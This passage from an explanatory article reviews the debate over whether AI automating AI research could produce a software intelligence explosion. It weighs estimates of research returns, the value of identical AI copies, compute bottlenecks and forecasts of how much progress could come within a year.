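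Sevilla replied that the growth assumptions come from standard economics. Models of innovation predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most economically useful tasks and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad declined to pursue this, saying that the paper is about a technological singularity and that economists generally regard an economic singularity as a fringe idea. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, saw no real distinction between the two, because economists generally think technological innovation is the main cause of long-run growth.

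Barnett is right about the mechanism, since the same feedback can operate in an economy or a research lab. But Riley Harris, who wrote the summary, pointed out in Thorstad's favor that AI that could automate most human work might still not be intelligent enough to overpower humanity.

Thorstad's answer to Sevilla describes the paper fairly, but it concedes a lot. If progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, then showing that ideas get harder is not enough, and the skeptic needs evidence that r is below 1. In semiconductors, Thorstad's prime example of declining research productivity, r was far above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort went through about four, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of output. Estimates of r for software are lower and fall on both sides of 1.

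### Do copies add up like different people?

The simplest model assumes that research labor doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. If labor instead grows more slowly than efficiency, Thorstad's two reasons combine, because labor may not keep up with the growing difficulty of research. Even with r = 2, the outcome depends heavily on how labor grows.

| Research labor rises with | Months for successive doublings of software efficiency, with r = 2 |
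|---|---|
| Software efficiency itself | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| Its square root | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Its logarithm | 12, 8.5, 8, 8.5, 9.6, 11.3 |

In the bottom row, each doubling of efficiency adds one unit of labor, so one, two, three and then four units are available for successive doublings. Progress speeds up at first and then slows down. It eventually slows at any value of r, because the research needed for each doubling keeps multiplying while labor grows by only a fixed amount.

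If labor means the number of copies, the top row is nearly true by definition, because halving the computing power an AI needs lets twice as many copies of it run on the same chips. The chess and Go results that Thorstad cites measure how much better one program plays with more computing power, so they don't directly show that extra copies add little. Whether twice as many copies do twice as much research is still an open question.

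Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that they do. In the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, the forum post that announced their paper, a critic objected that doubling ChatGPT's thinking time does not make its results twice as good. Accuracy rises linearly only when computing power rises exponentially. The critic added that human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, while AIs are identical clones.

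Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He imagined a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that could duplicate her. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and come up with new ones. A company that hired different people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so the more people it hired, the further its average recruit would fall below Ava's level. He concluded that research labor rises roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

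The critic accepted this for the first few Avas but argued that a large company made up entirely of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" that entrenched her blind spots and biases everywhere. Science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, the critic argued, and five instances of ChatGPT would not produce ideas five times as good for a research project.

Kirk-Giannini's reply is most convincing for research that divides into separate jobs, such as writing code or running many independent tests. The critic has a stronger case when it comes to choosing what to investigate, since a shared blind spot can mislead every copy. Past data on r can't settle the dispute because they reflect duplication among human researchers, who differ from one another, and identical copies might duplicate much more. If labor rose only with the square root of the number of copies, r would have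 to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

Copies also need chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments are the bottleneck in AI research and that running AI researchers would take computing power away from those experiments. It guesses, very roughly, that a lab uses 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and only 10 percent for experiments. Better software would let a lab run more copies on the same chips, but it would not allow more experiments unless it also reduced the computing power each one needs.

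Tadepalli adds that numbers may not make up for ability. In the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all. Acceleration then requires both that AI become more efficient at the tasks it can do and that the share of tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough. That share never has to reach zero, but if it stops shrinking, adding more copies of the AI eventually stops helping. A simple example comes from Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can go at most ten times as fast, however many Avas do the rest.

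## Estimates of whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns

Researchers estimate r from the years when humans did nearly all the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a standard model by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ / (efficiency)^β

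A higher λ means that extra research does more to speed up progress, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the two effects offset each other and r becomes a simple ratio:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

In Tadepalli's baseline, AI software becomes twice as efficient about every 9 months, while the staff of leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

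The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research input. This table keeps Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth and changes only the growth rate of research input, using other rates that Tadepalli mentions.

| Research input | Growth per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 23% | 4.4 |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 136% | 1.07 |
| Staff of leading companies plus computing power for experiments | 216% | 0.80 |

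Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow measure of research input can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. They add that often no input measure produces a model that fits the data significantly better than one in which research effort has no effect.

Efficiency growth is also uncertain. Tadepalli averages four estimates, three of which would give an r between 1.07 and 1.36, while the fourth would give 0.1. The fourth comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on the scale of computing. This weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware, though 0.1 is probably too low, because a company that already owns large machines can still use innovations that improve efficiency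 only on them.

### The published values

Eth and Davidson start from estimates by Epoch AI for several kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They adjust upward because better software also makes AI more capable, and reach a best guess of 1 to 4. Because hardware was growing in those years, they lower the guess to 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

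In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) settle on an estimate of 1.2. Tadepalli's comparison of published values also includes two estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
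| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, growing hardware | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, fixed hardware | – | 0.5–2 |

Tadepalli's comparison gives only the higher of Eth and Davidson's two ranges, although the lower one fits a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on fixed hardware. Several rows also draw on Epoch's work on image recognition, so their agreement on values near 1 is weaker support than it looks.

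Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much judgment goes into these numbers.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Past returns in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Raise it because efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Lower it because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it because larger hardware no longer opens up new algorithms | 1.7 |
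| Lower it because returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

Without the two upward steps, the same calculation gives about 0.4. The first step doubles r, based on toy machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Counting gains in capability is reasonable, but nobody knows how many extra copies of an AI a given gain is equivalent to.

A value of r estimated from past data also can't hold forever, because software on fixed hardware must have some limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research, and admit to a fair amount of guesswork. With their central values, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, when efficiency has risen very roughly a hundredfold, and progress slows from then on. Past data may be a fair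 guide to the first few doublings after automation, but they are weak evidence about the dozens of doublings that Thorstad's version of the hypothesis requires.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's bottleneck argument is that if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This also applies to physical work. Better hardware requires mines, factories and a lot of energy, and these are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips are also running into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and pushing more energy through a circuit can overheat it.

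These physical limits count mainly against an explosion that needs better chips. A software explosion doesn't need new factories, but it is limited to existing computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lists four resources that could run short: human labor for tasks AI can't do, and computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models.

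For human labor, Thorstad's factor of ten is the strictest case. It assumes that extra work on the fast tasks can't make up for any shortage of work on the slow ones. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labor could multiply research output by at most

(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With σ = 0 and a human share of one tenth, this gives Thorstad's factor of ten. With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, it gives about 370. That baseline comes from a model of the whole economy, since nobody has measured σ for AI research. The human share may also shrink. If it fell to a hundredth, even the strictest case would allow a hundredfold gain.

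Training time seems the easiest constraint to overcome. A leading model can take months to train, which would limit how short each round of improvement could be. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results changed by no more than two percentage points.

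### Can researchers replace computing power?

Experiments are a harder problem, but Eth and Davidson suggest several ways for AI researchers to keep making progress with fixed computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, careful design reduces the number of wasted experiments, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

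In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a strong shift toward it would suggest that either input can replace the other. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in computing power per researcher when relative prices change by 1 percent.

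If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough AI labor could sustain an intelligence explosion. If it is below 1, they are complements, and fixed computing power caps useful research effort. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software advanced, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI.

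Whitfill and Wu's result depends entirely on how they define the computing input. If they use total computing power for research, the elasticity of substitution between it and labor is 2.58, so the two are good substitutes. If they use the number of experiments near the size of a leading model, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Under the second definition, better algorithms also do not increase the number of experiments, because they stretch the computing power for experiments but enlarge the leading model just as much.

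Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training, and they say this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate were correctly specified, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed it, but doing so reversed the result.

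Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, on the border between the two cases. If large experiments are essential, the explosion they model would stall even though r exceeded 1 while computing power was growing. This is the most serious objection to projecting past returns onto fixed hardware, and the available data can't settle it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the r in the earlier table. Tasks that only humans can do place a ceiling on research output, and capability returns measure how many times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. Better capability can't replace efficiency, because it only spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

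To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than METR's time horizon and none that is longer. The lengths of METR's tasks then suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to hardware. Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, with these results.

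| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency growth matters most. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest growth, none leads to an explosion, compared with 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest.

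The capability condition is less secure than it looks. The 60 percent figure comes from only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour cuts it to about 30 percent. METR's self-contained tasks also provide little evidence about how well AI can choose what to investigate. If that work is hard to automate, the time horizon could keep doubling while people remain the bottleneck.

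Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for experiments and training, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it also leaves out some ways an explosion could happen. Research is never fully automated in the model, and it treats an AI with far better research judgment than any human only as a more efficient worker.

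### Why faster progress does not settle the matter

AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research, but Tadepalli notes that each publishes different statistics and that it is unclear which ones matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, for instance, divided its model research into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. It published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't use the ratings to calculate capability returns.

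Even a clear acceleration, such as the one METR recently found in capability scores, would not show that r exceeds 1 while companies are also adding staff and chips. Suppose r is 0.5 and research input doubles every year, so efficiency doubles every two years. If heavier investment makes research input quadruple every year instead, efficiency will double every year. Progress is then twice as fast although r has not changed, and it will slow again once companies stop adding the extra staff and chips.

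When companies first adopt AI assistance, it also adds to research input, which speeds up progress whether r is above or below 1. To estimate r from recent progress, researchers would have to count AI labor and computing power as inputs, or hold them fixed. Ho and Whitfill conclude that targeted experiments are the best next step.

### How large an explosion proponents expect

Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases research labor 900-fold. They expect software progress to become only about 8 times faster at first, with a range of 2 to 32, because parallel workers duplicate effort and computing power for experiments stays fixed. They then use simulations to estimate the chance that several years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in a short time.

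| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to 60 and 20 percent and warn against trusting the exact numbers. The simulations also assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks.

Most of this progress comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up that stayed constant for a year would bring four years of progress. The later acceleration is slight, with each doubling of software taking about 3 percent less time than the one before under their central values. Even an r below 1 could allow a lot of progress. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

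Thorstad's definition requires much more than this. Three years of recent progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better software as extra hardware. That is not the same as a thousandfold increase in intelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert is ahead of a typical expert.

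That would transform research, though it would fall far short of the gap between a person and a mouse. Ten years of progress in one year would come closer, but Davidson and Houlden consider it unlikely. They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless there is a major change in how AI works. Their central forecast is a large jump, then a brief, mild acceleration, then a slowdown. Thorstad, by contrast, is arguing against growth that keeps accelerating across several orders of magnitude of intelligence.
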